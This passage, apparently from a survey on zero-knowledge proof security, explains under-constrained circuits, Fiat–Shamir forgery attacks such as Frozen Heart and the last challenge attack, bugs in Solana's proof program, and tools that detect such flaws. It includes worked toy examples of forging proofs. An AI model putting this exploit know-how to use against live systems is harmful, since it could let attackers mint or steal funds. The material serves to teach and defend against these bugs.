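Zcash's developers created Halo2, a Rust library, and used it for the Orchard pool, where they also missed a constraint. Halo2 separates assignment from constraints more visibly than Circom does. The developer fills a table with values in one function and defines the equations those values must satisfy in another. They can still assign a value and forget to constrain it.

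A zkEVM developed by the Privacy and Scaling Explorations group (PSE) and Scroll, a proof system that checks the execution of Ethereum transactions, was missing a constraint in its circuit for shifting a number's bits. The circuit stored the size of the shift in `shift` and a copy of its lowest byte in `shf0`, which it used to compute the power of two for the shift. The assignment code set `shf0` correctly, but no equation tied it to `shift`. A prover could set `shift` to 1 and `shf0` to 2, and prove that shifting the number 2 left by one place gives 8 instead of 4.

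The same zkEVM had a wrap-around bug in its circuit for remainders. To show that r is the remainder when a is divided by n, the prover supplies a quotient k, and the circuit checks that k · n + r = a. But the circuit did this arithmetic modulo 2^256, since Ethereum's numbers have 256 bits. Dividing 2^255 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, but a prover could claim a remainder of 0 by choosing k = 2^255, because 3 · 2^255 = 2^256 + 2^255, which reduces to 2^255 modulo 2^256. The fix was to require k · n + r to be less than 2^256 before reduction.

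Newer code has repeated these errors. Code4rena (2025) reviewed a function written with gnark, a Go library for circuits, that was meant to check that a value was smaller than a particular prime. A hint function split the value into a high part and a low part, and returned an error if the value was too large. The circuit limited the size of each part but never checked that together they made up the original value, so a prover could supply zeros for both parts, whatever the value was. Another function in the same file included this check, so its author evidently knew the right pattern.

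Comparison circuits have also remained a weak point. Auditors at NCC Group (2023) found that a comparison circuit in Penumbra, a private trading network, accepted many invalid pairs of numbers, while its addition and multiplication circuits wrongly rejected some legitimate calculations. zkSecurity's *Underconstrained Comparison Can Be Exploited to Drain Funds* describes a flaw in the circuits for Renegade, an exchange that hides its users' orders. The flaw would let an attacker set an extremely high price for one token and use a tiny amount of it to take another token out of the pool. The recommended fix follows circomlib's `LessThan`, with properly constrained bits.

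### Constraints lost after the developer wrote them

A compiler or standard library can weaken even careful source code. *Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, August 2026) presented LIEZZ, a tool that tests for this. It generates small random programs in Circom, gnark, Corset and Noir. It runs each program on two inputs that give different outputs, then combines the input from one run with the output from the other. Because the programs are deterministic, this combination must be false, and a correct system has to reject it.

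LIEZZ changes a single use of one input and tries several ways of splicing the two runs together. Mixing their intermediate values at random would usually break some unrelated equation, so the system would reject the witness and a missing equation elsewhere would go undetected.

One bug LIEZZ found was in Noir's standard function for multiplying a fixed point on an elliptic curve by a number. Multiplying by 0 gives a special result called the point at infinity, which the function marks with a flag. The test program returned 123 if the flag was set and 42 otherwise, so an input of 1 should give an ordinary point and the output 42. LIEZZ combined the input and the point's coordinates from a run with input 1 with the flag and the output 123 from a run with input 0. Noir accepted the result because no equation required the flag to match the coordinates.

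In total, the researchers found 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness:

| System | Soundness bug |
|---|---|
| Circom | The prover flips a sign when converting constraints to another format |
| Corset | The compiler wrongly discards complex constraints |
| Corset | The compiler omits constraints after return statements |
| gnark | A curve multiplication uses unconstrained hints |
| Noir | The proving software drops parts of large constraints |
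| Noir | The point-at-infinity flag is unconstrained |
| Noir | The compiler wrongly removes type conversions |

Developers fixed all of these except the first Corset bug, which they confirmed but gave low priority because no production system uses the affected component. Reporting the large-constraint bug in Noir earned a $70,000 reward.

The researchers tested whether an older tool, Circuzz, which runs only honest calculations, would have found these soundness failures. They gave it ten attempts of seven days each for every bug with a fix. It exposed none of the failures that LIEZZ had revealed by getting a false witness accepted. It found the Circom sign error once, but only because the error also caused valid proofs to fail. LIEZZ found the large-constraint bug in all ten attempts, in a median of 81 minutes, but found the second Corset bug only once. LIEZZ can also miss bugs that change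 the program before the witness generator runs, as Noir's type-conversion bug did, because even the honest runs could then be wrong, leaving LIEZZ no correct pair to combine. The researchers noticed the Noir bug because it caused a crash.

The Circom sign error and the large-constraint bug in Noir also show a limit of auditing. In both cases, the compiler's output was correct, and the software that prepares the proof introduced the error later. An auditor could have read every line of the source code and every equation the compiler produced without finding anything wrong.

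## Attacks on the Fiat–Shamir step (2022–2026)

A circuit with every constraint it needs can still give no protection if a dishonest prover can influence the challenges that test the proof. The Fiat–Shamir transform derives those challenges from a hash, and a prover who has seen a challenge can still change any value left out of the hash.

### Forging a Schnorr proof

Schnorr's proof, one of the simplest in use, shows that the prover knows the exponent w in h = g^w. The prover picks a random r and sends R = g^r. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, the prover answers with z = r + c · w, and the verifier checks that

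g^z = R · h^c

For example, let g = 2 and multiply modulo 23. The powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so we reduce exponents modulo 11. A prover whose secret is w = 7 has the public value h = 2^7 ≡ 13. With r = 3 and c = 4, R is 8 and z is 3 + 28 = 31 ≡ 9. Both sides of the check then equal 6.

In the non-interactive version, the prover should compute c as a hash of h and R. Suppose the programmer hashes only R. A forger starts with R = 6, and the hash returns, say, c = 5. The forger picks z = 4 and looks for an h that satisfies 2^4 = 6 · h^5. Since 6 · 18 = 108 ≡ 16 modulo 23, h^5 must be 18. Raising both sides to the ninth power leaves h on the left, because 5 · 9 = 45 ≡ 1 modulo 11, and gives h = 12. The forger now has a valid proof that they know the exponent of 12, although they never computed it. Anyone could find that exponent by trial in such a small group, but nobody could in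 a real one. If the hash had included h, switching to h = 12 would have changed c, and the check would almost certainly have failed.

This forger can't choose h in advance, so they can't impersonate the owner of an existing key, but the attack works when the prover supplies the statement along with the proof. Leaving R out of the hash is worse, because the forger then knows c before choosing R. To attack h = 13 when c = 4, they pick z = 5 and set R = 2^5 / 13^4 ≡ 12, which passes the check. The same method works for any h, including someone else's public key.

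Cryptographers call the transform weak if the hash omits the statement and strong if it includes it.

### The Frozen Heart disclosures

In April 2022, Trail of Bits, in *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022), reported faulty hashing in seven code repositories. It named the flaw Frozen Heart, from letters in "forging of zero knowledge proofs" and the transform's place at the heart of most proof systems. Girault's proof is a relative of Schnorr's, Bulletproofs mostly show that a hidden amount lies within a range, and PlonK is a SNARK with a universal setup. Trail of Bits had notified the developers on 18 March, and by 12 April the repositories stood as follows:

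| Developer | Repository | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ZenGo | zk-paillier | Patched |
| ING Bank | zkrp | Deleted |
| SECBIT Labs | ckb-zkp | No contact |
| Adjoint | bulletproofs | No contact |
| Dusk Network | plonk | Patched |
| Iden3 | SnarkJS | Patched |
| ConsenSys | gnark | Patched |

The weakness was known by 2012, when Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi published attacks on weak Fiat–Shamir in Helios, an online voting system. Trail of Bits blamed its persistence on poor documentation. Most papers describe the interactive protocol, mention that Fiat–Shamir makes it non-interactive, and leave the details to the reader. The PlonK paper told implementers to hash the "transcript" without specifying exactly what it contained, and several got it wrong. The Bulletproofs paper gave instructions, but they were insecure. According to Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have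 led to the theft* (2023), that error lasted more than four years. MITRE's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as *CVE-2022-29566* (2022), in an entry about the paper itself.

Trail of Bits recommends hashing every public value in the statement and every public value the prover computes during the proof. Ordinary tests don't catch an omission, because the prover and verifier in the same library leave out the same value and so compute the same challenge. Test vectors, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs, would catch it, but Trail of Bits doubted that anyone would produce them for every proof system.

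### How common the error was

Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source code and found 36 weak implementations across 12 proof systems. In a conference talk on the same work, *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024), they gave the sample size as more than 75 implementations, so nearly half were weak. The survey included code whether or not it protected anything valuable, so the share could be quite different among systems holding real money.

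Researchers already knew that weak hashing breaks Schnorr's proof, but its effect on newer systems with several rounds and challenges was less clear. The survey proves that it breaks four of them: Bulletproofs, PlonK, Spartan, and Wesolowski's proof that someone has carried out a slow computation.

Their attack on PlonK amounts to solving one linear equation. PlonK's verifier tests an equation between polynomials at a random point ζ. The public inputs x₁, …, xₖ enter this equation only through the sum

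x₁L₁(ζ) + … + xₖLₖ(ζ)

where the Lᵢ are fixed polynomials. If the hash that produces ζ omits the public inputs, a forger can fill the rest of the proof with arbitrary polynomials, compute ζ, and work out the total T that this sum must have. They can then choose all but one of the public inputs and solve for the last. For example, modulo 97 with L₁(ζ) = 3, L₂(ζ) = 5 and T = 40, a forger who wants x₁ = 7 needs 5x₂ = 19, which gives x₂ = 62.

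The forger can't control the last input, so an application might reject it. But a nullifier normally looks like a random number, and payment systems accept any unused one. Dusk Network, a blockchain for private payments, made nullifiers public inputs in its design. A forger could therefore create a coin worth one trillion DUSK, invent the coin that supposedly paid for it, and solve for the nullifier. Dusk launched a public test network four days after learning of the flaw and deployed a fix on 11 April 2022. No user funds were at risk. Dao and colleagues don't know whether anyone carried out the attack, because forged proofs look like honest ones.

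Incognito Chain, another private payment system, had handled real money since November 2019. It checked that the total amounts entering and leaving a transaction were equal, and used Bulletproofs to check that each amount was between 0 and 2^64 − 1. With weak hashing, a forger could solve for amounts outside that range that passed both checks, and so create tokens. Dao and colleagues reported the flaw on 25 April 2023, a year after Frozen Heart became public, and Incognito deployed a patch six days later.

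Better tools can prevent some of these omissions. Merlin, a library that records the messages and derives the challenges, cannot detect that a programmer forgot to add a value. Dao and colleagues designed a replacement, Decree, that has the programmer list the expected values and their order beforehand and raises an error if one is missing. The programmer must still write a complete list.

### The last challenge

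A hash can include the full statement and still omit something the prover sends later. SnarkJS had patched Frozen Heart but still had a flaw of this kind. Nguyễn and Hồ reported in *Forging proofs by exploiting a flawed Fiat-Shamir transformation in the PLONK implementation* (2023) that it let a forger prove any false statement. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov later catalogued such errors, and they argue that these errors deserve as much attention as a missing statement because they all allow forgery.

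gnark, which had also patched Frozen Heart, was vulnerable to what Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, named the last challenge attack. It concerns KZG, a way of committing to polynomials that uses the powers-of-tau setup. To prove that a committed polynomial has a claimed value at a point zᵢ, the prover sends a curve point Wᵢ. The verifier computes another curve point, Fᵢ, from the commitment and the claimed value, then uses pairings to check that

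Fᵢ + zᵢ · Wᵢ = τ · Wᵢ

where τ is the secret number from the setup.

PlonK needs two of these checks, for points z₁ and z₂. Pairings are slow, so the verifier multiplies the second equation by a challenge u, adds it to the first, and checks the sum once. This is safe if the prover must fix W₁ and W₂ before learning u. A prover who knows u in advance can make an error in one equation cancel an error in the other.

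In September 2023, auditors from the security company OpenZeppelin found that a verifier written for Linea left W₁ and W₂ out of the hash that produced u. Linea is a rollup, a blockchain that runs transactions elsewhere and posts the results with proofs to a base chain, here Ethereum. To exploit the flaw, a forger takes two curve points A and B with B = τ · A from any honest proof. They choose the public inputs and everything else in the false proof except W₁ and W₂, compute u, and solve

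W₁ + u · W₂ = A

F₁ + u · F₂ + z₁ · W₁ + u · z₂ · W₂ = B

These are two linear equations in W₁ and W₂. A small example omits the encoding and works modulo 97, with τ = 10, A = 3, and B = 30. If F₁ = 4, F₂ = 6, z₁ = 5, z₂ = 7, and u = 2, the solution is W₁ = 52 and W₂ = 24. The first sum is 52 + 48 = 100 ≡ 3, and the second is 4 + 12 + 260 + 336 = 612 ≡ 30. The combined check passes because 30 is 10 times 3, but neither original equation holds.

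Unlike the attack on weak PlonK, this one lets the forger choose every public input. Ciobotaru and colleagues concluded that a forger could have used it to steal everything in the rollup by proving a false update to its accounts. The auditors found the flaw before the verifier's release, and gnark's maintainers published a fix in October 2023. The mistake is easy to make because the prover never has to respond to u, which exists only to reduce the verifier's work, so u looks like an internal detail that needs less protection.

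### Two bugs in Solana's confidential transfers

Confidential transfers on Solana, a large public blockchain, hide the amounts that users send. The ZK ElGamal Proof program, part of the software that Solana's validators run, checks the proofs for these transfers. On 16 April 2025, a researcher called LonelySloth reported that the program left some values out of its Fiat–Shamir hash. This flaw could have let an attacker mint unlimited tokens or withdraw tokens from any account. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, auditors had already examined the program.

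Engineers privately sent validator operators a patch the next day. Within hours they found a similar error elsewhere in the code and prepared a second patch. They announced the fixes publicly on 18 April, after validators holding a supermajority of the network's stake had installed them.

In June, a researcher at zkSecurity found another missing value, in a proof about transfer fees. A token can charge, say, 1% of each transfer, rounded up, to a maximum of 2 tokens. The fee is then 1 on a transfer of 50 and 2 on a transfer of 300. The sender encrypts the fee and has to prove that it equals either the percentage or the maximum, without revealing which.

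This requires an OR proof, which combines two Schnorr-like proofs and lets the prover fake one. A prover can easily fake a Schnorr proof by choosing the challenge first, as in the earlier example with R missing from the hash. The verifier therefore issues one challenge c and requires the two proofs' challenges to add up to c. The prover can choose one of them early, but c then determines the other, so at least one proof has to be genuine.

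Solana's verifier combined the equations from both proofs into a single check using another hashed challenge, w, much as Linea's verifier used u. But the hash that produced w omitted the challenge the prover had chosen. A forger could compute w first, then pick the challenge that made the combined equation balance. The fix took one line of code. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that the omission is easy to overlook because challenges usually come from the verifier, so programmers don't expect to have to hash them.

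A forger could have set any fee, including one that destroyed a recipient's tokens or created new tokens for the authority that collects fees. zkSecurity argues that the recipient and the authority could have detected an attack, because they can decrypt the amounts. This makes the absence of known attacks more reassuring here than it was for Dusk.

Solana disabled confidential transfers on 11 June, the day after the report, and turned off the whole proof program on 19 June. The Solana Foundation's second *Post Mortem* (2025) says that almost nobody was using the feature yet, so a long shutdown did little harm. After the shutdown, an audit in August and September found no high- or medium-severity flaws, according to Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025), and a four-week audit by zkSecurity found no serious ones. Solana Compass, a trade site, reported that confidential transfers returned on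 17 June 2026, a year after the shutdown.

### When the hash leaves nothing out

Adding the missing values to the hash fixes all these bugs. The usual security proof for a complete hash relies on the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a random function. Real hash functions don't fit this model, because each has a short program that anyone can run, study, or build into a circuit.

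Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed cryptographic schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but completely insecure with any real hash function. Goldwasser and Kalai (2003) constructed interactive protocols that are sound when run live but unsound after the Fiat–Shamir transform, whatever hash function the designer picks. These constructions build in a weakness that only someone with a short description of the hash function, such as its code, can exploit. A random function has no such description. Because these protocols were designed to fail, people who built proof systems generally saw no practical threat in them.

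*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presents an attack of this kind on a standard system. It applies to proofs based on GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum that checks a circuit layer by layer, starting from the output. Software such as Polyhedra's Expander uses this approach. GKR is attractive partly because the prover commits to the witness but not to the intermediate values in the layers.

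Suppose the prover claims that a circuit outputs two numbers, y₀ and y₁. These define a straight line with height y₀ at 0 and y₁ at 1. The verifier picks a random point r and calculates the line's height there. The rest of the protocol checks whether the line for the circuit's real output has the same height at r. Two different lines cross at most once, so a false claim almost always fails.

In the non-interactive version, r is a hash of the circuit's digest (a short fingerprint of the circuit), the claimed output, and the commitment to the witness. Nothing is missing from this hash. But the attacker can write a circuit that works as follows:

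1. Treat the witness as the digest of some circuit.
2. Compute the commitment to that witness.
3. Hash the digest, the claimed output (0, 0), and the commitment, and call the result γ.
4. Output (γ, γ − 1).

The circuit's two outputs always differ by one, so it can never output (0, 0). The attacker claims that it does and supplies the circuit's own digest as the witness. The circuit then performs the same calculation as the verifier, so γ equals r. The line for the real output is γ − X, which is zero at X = γ, the point the verifier checks. The line for the claimed output (0, 0) is zero everywhere, so the two lines agree at that point and the attacker can complete the rest of the proof honestly.

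For example, if the hash gives 41 modulo 97, the real output is (41, 40), and its line reaches zero only at 41. A random challenge would equal 41 with probability 1/97, but this attack succeeds every time. The circuit has to receive its own digest as a witness because hard-coding the digest would change the circuit, and therefore the digest.

A second version of the attack hides a backdoor in almost any circuit. The altered circuit computes the original result y, then passes it to a selector along with the output y* that the attacker wants to claim. The selector computes

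(a − b) · (y − y*) + y*

The circuit always sets a = γ and b = γ − 1, so a − b = 1 and the selector returns y. The altered circuit therefore computes the same function as the original. But the attacker pretends that a and b are both 0, in which case the selector would return y*. The circuit computes γ by simulating the verifier's hashes, so that the verifier checks the selector's inputs at a point where the real and pretended values agree. Because every output is correct, testing the outputs could not reveal the backdoor, and a reviewer would have to find it in the circuit's structure.

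### What the attack requires

The attacker has to choose the circuit, or at least how it is written. An AI developer proving something about its own model might be able to do this, but a thief attacking a payment system whose developers fixed an honest circuit in advance can't. The attacker must also know the exact hash function and commitment scheme. The circuit needs enough layers to compute both the commitment and the hash, and the witness needs room for a digest. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, a discussion on the Vac research forum, also lists as a condition that GKR doesn't make the prover commit to the intermediate values. Many other proof systems require that commitment, and Khovratovich and colleagues don't know how to attack them.

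The researchers' main proposed defence is to ensure that the circuit has too few layers to compute the hash. Designers could use a hash function that needs more layers, or have the prover commit to some intermediate values so that each part of the circuit has fewer layers. Polyhedra adopted defences of this kind after the researchers told it about the attack, but nobody has proved that they are sufficient. Banning circuits that contain the hash function doesn't work, because a circuit that can run any program can be given one that computes the hash. The researchers describe attacks on these universal circuits too, though some need an impractically large number of layers. The simple, fixed circuits that some systems check with GKR, such as one that multiplies a list of numbers, appear to be safe.

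The security researcher Bruce Schneier doubted that the result would lead to practical attacks. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, published on Schneier on Security, he wrote that it extends a known problem to "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived) situations". That is a reasonable description of the circuits, and most of the deployed systems discussed above don't meet the attack's conditions. But soundness has to hold even when a prover deliberately contrives the situation. Circuits that compute the verifier's hash also occur in honest use, because a proof that checks another proof often has to include such a circuit.

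A later paper by Ciobotaru and colleagues, on the last challenge attack, cites this one as evidence that even strong Fiat–Shamir may not be enough when the prover can choose the statement. Theorists have built versions of the transform whose security rests on standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, without treating the hash as random. So far these mainly cover deterministic computations, in which the prover supplies no witness, so they don't yet replace SNARKs that need one.

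## Counting the bugs and detecting them automatically (2023–2026)

The flaws described so far came to light one at a time, so they don't show which kinds are common. The 2024 survey by Chaliasos and colleagues was the first systematic attempt to count them. Its catalogue contains 141 vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024. The researchers went through 107 audit reports on systems that use SNARKs, took the critical and high-impact findings, and left out ordinary software faults unrelated to proofs. They added public disclosures and security bugs from the issue trackers of popular projects, then sorted everything by where the fault lay:

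| Where the fault lay | Audits | Disclosures | Bug trackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 86 | 10 | 3 | 99 |
| Compiler or witness generator | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Setup, prover or verifier | 7 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| Surrounding application | 8 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 101 | 16 | 24 | 141 |

Of the 99 circuit bugs, 95 broke soundness and 4 broke completeness, according to the survey's text, though one of its tables lists 94 and 5. The survey also classifies 95 of the 99 (96%) as under-constrained.

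People have since quoted that percentage as if it applied to every SNARK bug. Nethermind's *ZK Circuit Security* (2025), a guide from a company that audits circuits, attributes about 96% of documented bugs in SNARK-based systems to under-constrained circuits. The correct share is 95 out of 141, or 67%. Only 14 of those 95 were like the Tornado Cash bug, where the code assigned a value and never constrained it. In 32, the developer had translated the program's logic into constraints wrongly, and in 8 the arithmetic of the finite field caused the bug.

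The 67% also depends heavily on where the researchers looked. Circuits account for 85% of the bugs from audits but only 3 of the 24 from bug trackers, where most were in compilers and proving software. This is probably because a project usually pays auditors to read its own circuits and takes the compiler and proof system as given. The catalogue leaves out unaudited code and unpublished reports. Chaliasos and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour bugs that are easier to detect, and that many of the reports lacked a working exploit, so some of the bugs may have been harmless. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of what auditors find than of what remains in deployed code.

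Auditors mostly found these bugs by reading the code. Of the 75 audits that reported SNARK vulnerabilities, only five used a tool built to find them, and four of those used Picus.

### Looking for suspicious code

A tool that looks for soundness bugs has to consider witnesses that no honest program would produce. The approach that takes the least computation is to look for code that often permits such witnesses. Circomspect, a free tool from Trail of Bits, reads Circom source code and warns about patterns on a fixed list, such as a value assigned with `<--`. It runs quickly because it doesn't try to solve the circuit's equations.

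For the same reason, it can't tell whether another equation already restricts the value. Circomlib's test for zero assigns the inverse with `<--`. The circuit is correct, but *zkFuzz* reports that pattern-matching tools flag it. A developer who gets many false warnings may stop reading them.

### Looking for a second answer

Picus, which Pailoor, Chen and colleagues presented in 2023, checks the equations themselves to see whether two witnesses can have the same inputs but different outputs. If they can, a dishonest prover can choose which output to prove.

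A circuit that halves a number and rounds down makes a good small example. The zkFuzz researchers found a faulty one in a library called circom-monolith. For an input x, the program computes the half, y, and the remainder, b, and the constraints are

b = x − 2y

b · (1 − b) = 0

The second equation makes b either 0 or 1. In the field of 97 elements, the check goes as follows:

1. Mark x as fixed, because both witnesses must have the same input.
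2. Look for equations that fix another variable. This happens, for example, when everything else in an equation is fixed and the remaining variable appears once, multiplied by a non-zero constant. Here the first equation has two unknowns and the second allows two values of b, so neither settles anything.
3. Write out the equations twice, once with y and b and once with y′ and b′, keeping the same x. Add the condition that y and y′ differ.
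4. Give all of this to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist.

The solver can return x = 7 with y = 3 and b = 1 in one copy, and y′ = 52 and b′ = 0 in the other. The second solution satisfies the constraints because 2 · 52 = 104 ≡ 7 (mod 97), so a prover could claim that half of 7 is 52.

To repair the circuit for inputs up to 63, a developer could build y from five bits, so that

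x = b + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄ + 32b₅

where b and every bᵢ must be 0 or 1. Six bits can't reach 97, so nothing wraps around and each x has only one set of bits. Step 2 now fixes all the bits, and y follows from them. The tool can declare this circuit safe without calling the solver, which matters because the solver is the slow part.

Veridise's *Picus* gives one of three answers, according to its documentation. "Unsafe" means it found two conflicting witnesses, which it can save as files for the developer to inspect. "Safe" means it proved that no such pair exists. "Unknown" means it did neither.

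### Circuits that are deterministic but wrong

A circuit can allow exactly one output for every input and still allow the wrong one. *zkFuzz* gives a money-transfer circuit from a project called zvm as an example. This is the circuit mentioned earlier whose author checked the sender's balance only with an assertion, so the equations that remain are essentially

sender's new balance = sender's old balance − amount

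recipient's new balance = recipient's old balance + amount

In the earlier overdraft example, someone with 3 coins who sends 5 ends up with 95 modulo 97, the only value that satisfies the first equation. Picus would search for a second output, prove that none exists, and report that the circuit is safe, even though the sender has gone from 3 coins to 95.

Picus's documentation describes "safe" as a guarantee that the circuit is not under-constrained. That is true only if "under-constrained" means that the circuit allows two outputs for the same input. The transfer circuit is under-constrained in a wider sense, because it accepts a payment that the program would have refused. This kind of bug, where a circuit accepts an input on which the program should have stopped, made up 55.2% of the bugs in the zkFuzz researchers' tests.

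### Checking a circuit against its specification

To catch the transfer bug, a tool needs a description of what the circuit should do. CIVER lets a developer write one as preconditions on the inputs and postconditions that the outputs must meet whenever the preconditions hold. For the transfer, the precondition could be that the old balances and the amount are at most 15, and the postcondition could be that the sender's new balance is at most 15. The inputs 3 and 5 meet the precondition, but the output of 95 breaks the postcondition, so the circuit fails the check. CIVER checks a large circuit in parts, so it doesn't have to solve all the equations at once.

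The developer has to write these conditions, and someone who overlooked overdrafts when writing the circuit may overlook them again when writing the specification. A faulty circuit can pass if the specification is wrong or incomplete. Having someone else write the specification would reduce this risk but take more work.

### Using the program as the specification

The zkFuzz tool avoids this work by treating the witness generator as the specification. Like other fuzzers, it tries large numbers of unusual inputs, but it also alters the program under test. It removes the assertions, replaces assigned values with random ones, and sometimes swaps one operator for another. It then runs the original and altered programs on the same input. If the altered program produces a different output and the original constraints accept it, the tool has found a soundness bug and a false witness that demonstrates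 it.

On the transfer circuit, the original program stops when someone with 3 coins tries to send 5. The altered program has no assertion, so it continues and outputs 95. The constraints accept this output, so zkFuzz reports a bug without needing a specification from the developer.

Random values alone would rarely satisfy the constraints in a field of realistic size, so zkFuzz guides its search in two ways. It scores each altered program by how far its results are from satisfying the equations, keeps the closest ones more often, and combines their changes. It also favours extreme values. Half of its random numbers come from the hundred just below the field's size, and nearly all the rest are 10 or less. Such values can expose the bug in the halving circuit. With x = 96 and y = 96, the remainder is 96 − 192 = −96 ≡ 1, so the constraints accept 96 as half of 96. The same happens in a field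 of any odd prime size p when x = y = p − 1, which is in the upper range that zkFuzz favours.

A fuzzer can't certify a circuit, because it can miss bugs. It also relies on the program being correct. For example, the faulty OR circuit described earlier sets z = x + y, which gives 2 when both bits are 1. If the developer writes this with `<==`, the program and the constraint contain the same mistake. zkFuzz reports no bug because the two agree, and Picus reports none because each pair of inputs allows only one value of z. A postcondition that z must be 0 or 1 would expose the mistake.

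Fuzzing has nonetheless found serious bugs in widely used code. zk-regex is a library for proving that a hidden text matches a pattern, for example that it contains a valid email address. Chaliasos, Al-Fath and Donaldson (2025), in *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits*, built a fuzzer for the library and found 13 new bugs, all of which the developers confirmed. zkFuzz found 11 confirmed bugs in the same library, which let a prover claim to have a matching text without having one. Across all the code tested, zkFuzz found 59 previously unknown bugs, 39 of which developers had confirmed when the paper appeared.

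### Six tools and 70 real bugs

In July 2026, Kolozyan and colleagues published an independent test of six Circom tools. They started with the 29 Circom bugs in the 2024 catalogue and added serious ones from audits and disclosures, for a total of 70. They ran each tool on the faulty code in a minimal wrapper and, where the original project still compiled, on the whole project, with a limit of ten minutes per run. A tool got credit only if its output identified the known bug, and two of the researchers checked unclear cases by hand.

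The six tools between them found 32 of the 70 isolated bugs (45.7%) and 11 of the 56 bugs in whole projects (19.6%). A developer who ran only one tool would have found fewer.

The two percentages exaggerate the effect of moving to a whole project because they cover different sets of bugs. Of the 56 bugs that the researchers could test both ways, the tools found 20 (36%) in isolation and 11 (20%) in the projects. The other 14 bugs, whose projects no longer compiled, were much easier, and the tools found 12 of them in isolation. Five bugs turned up only in the project test, so isolating code doesn't always help.

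The results varied greatly with the cause of the bug:

| Root cause | Found in isolation | Found in whole projects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input constraints | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Logic wrongly translated into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Assigned but unconstrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Field arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
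| Specification implemented wrongly | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Other programming errors | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

(The paper's text gives 20% for assigned-but-unconstrained bugs in projects, but only the table's 2 of 5 fits the total of 11.)

The tools found every isolated bug in which the code assigned a value without constraining it, a fault visible in the equations alone. They found none of the six design bugs, in which the equations may do exactly what the developer intended but the intention was wrong. Several groups are very small, so the differences between the middle rows mean little.

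Many of CIVER's failures came from errors and timeouts, not from the difficulty of the bug. On the 70 isolated bugs, it stopped with an error 26 times and ran out of time 14 times. It completed the other 30 runs and found the bug in 20 of them. Better engineering could therefore improve its results considerably without a new method. The researchers also used only modes that need no hand-written conditions, so the test left out CIVER's main strength.

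Timeouts are harder to fix. Most timeouts in whole projects came from solver queries. *zkFuzz* proves that deciding whether a circuit is under-constrained is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Real circuits may be easier than the worst case, and researchers are building solvers specifically for finite fields.

Kolozyan and colleagues didn't measure false positives, so their detection rates don't show how many false warnings a developer would have to read for each real bug. But they say Circomspect and another tool, Ecne, were much noisier than the rest.

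### Why the tools' own papers report better results

The zkFuzz researchers ran their own comparison on 452 circuits, with two hours for each. In its strongest configuration, their tool found 85 of 88 bugs, or about 97%, with no false positives:

| Tool | Bugs found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| zkFuzz | 85 | 0 |
| Circomspect | 63 | 74 |
| ZKAP | 43 | 41 |
| Picus | 22 or 23, depending on the solver | 0 |
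| ConsCS | 14 | 0 |

The 88 bugs are those that at least one of the tools found, so a bug that they all missed can't lower any tool's score. The researchers acknowledge that they can't report how many bugs the tools missed. If Kolozyan and colleagues had counted this way, they would have dropped the 38 bugs that every tool missed, and the six tools together would have scored 32 out of 32.

A tool's measured detection rate also depends on which circuits it is tested on. In the zkFuzz comparison, 58 of the 88 bugs were in circuits with fewer than 100 constraints. Picus found 22 or 23 of those and none of the 30 in larger circuits, so it would score much better on a test made up mostly of small circuits than on a test of whole applications.

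Circomspect's results differ most, with 63 bugs found in the zkFuzz comparison and only one in the 2026 test. Different scoring may explain part of the gap. In the zkFuzz comparison, a tool succeeded if it correctly flagged a circuit as unsafe, so a general warning about `<--` could count. In the 2026 test, Kolozyan and colleagues required the tool's output to match a particular bug.

Other tools have also done worse outside their own papers. ZKAP's developers treat unused inputs as vulnerabilities, while the zkFuzz researchers don't, and ZKAP crashed on some code written for recent versions of Circom. The ConsCS paper counts a correct verdict on a safe circuit as a success, so its success rate doesn't measure how often the tool finds bugs. Someone choosing a tool should give more weight to the 2026 test, because its researchers started with bugs that people had already found by other means.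 But those bugs came largely from audits, and neither comparison measures how well a tool catches simpler mistakes before an audit, which might be its main value.

### Where practitioners think the tools are weakest

Kolozyan and colleagues also surveyed 48 people who work on these systems, 36 of them developers or researchers and 12 of them auditors. They had contacted 200, mostly through personal channels, so the answers come from a small and well-connected group. The survey asked which kinds of bug are hard to find by hand and which ones existing tools, including language models, cover adequately:

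| Kind of bug | Hard to find by hand | Adequately covered by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Integration with the rest of the system | 26% | 5% |
| Misuse of cryptographic building blocks | 33% | 12% |
| Flaws in the proof system | 60% | 15% |
| Fiat–Shamir errors | 44% | 25% |
| Semantic mismatches | 53% | 30% |
| Under-constrained circuits | 72% | 70% |
| Arithmetic errors | 44% | 78% |

Practitioners rated tool coverage lowest for integration bugs, but few find those bugs hard to spot by hand. Proof-system flaws look more worrying, because 60% of practitioners consider them hard to find and only 15% think tools cover them. The BCTV14 flaw was in the proof system. A circuit analyser would not have found it, or a value missing from a Fiat–Shamir hash, because neither fault appears in the circuit's equations.

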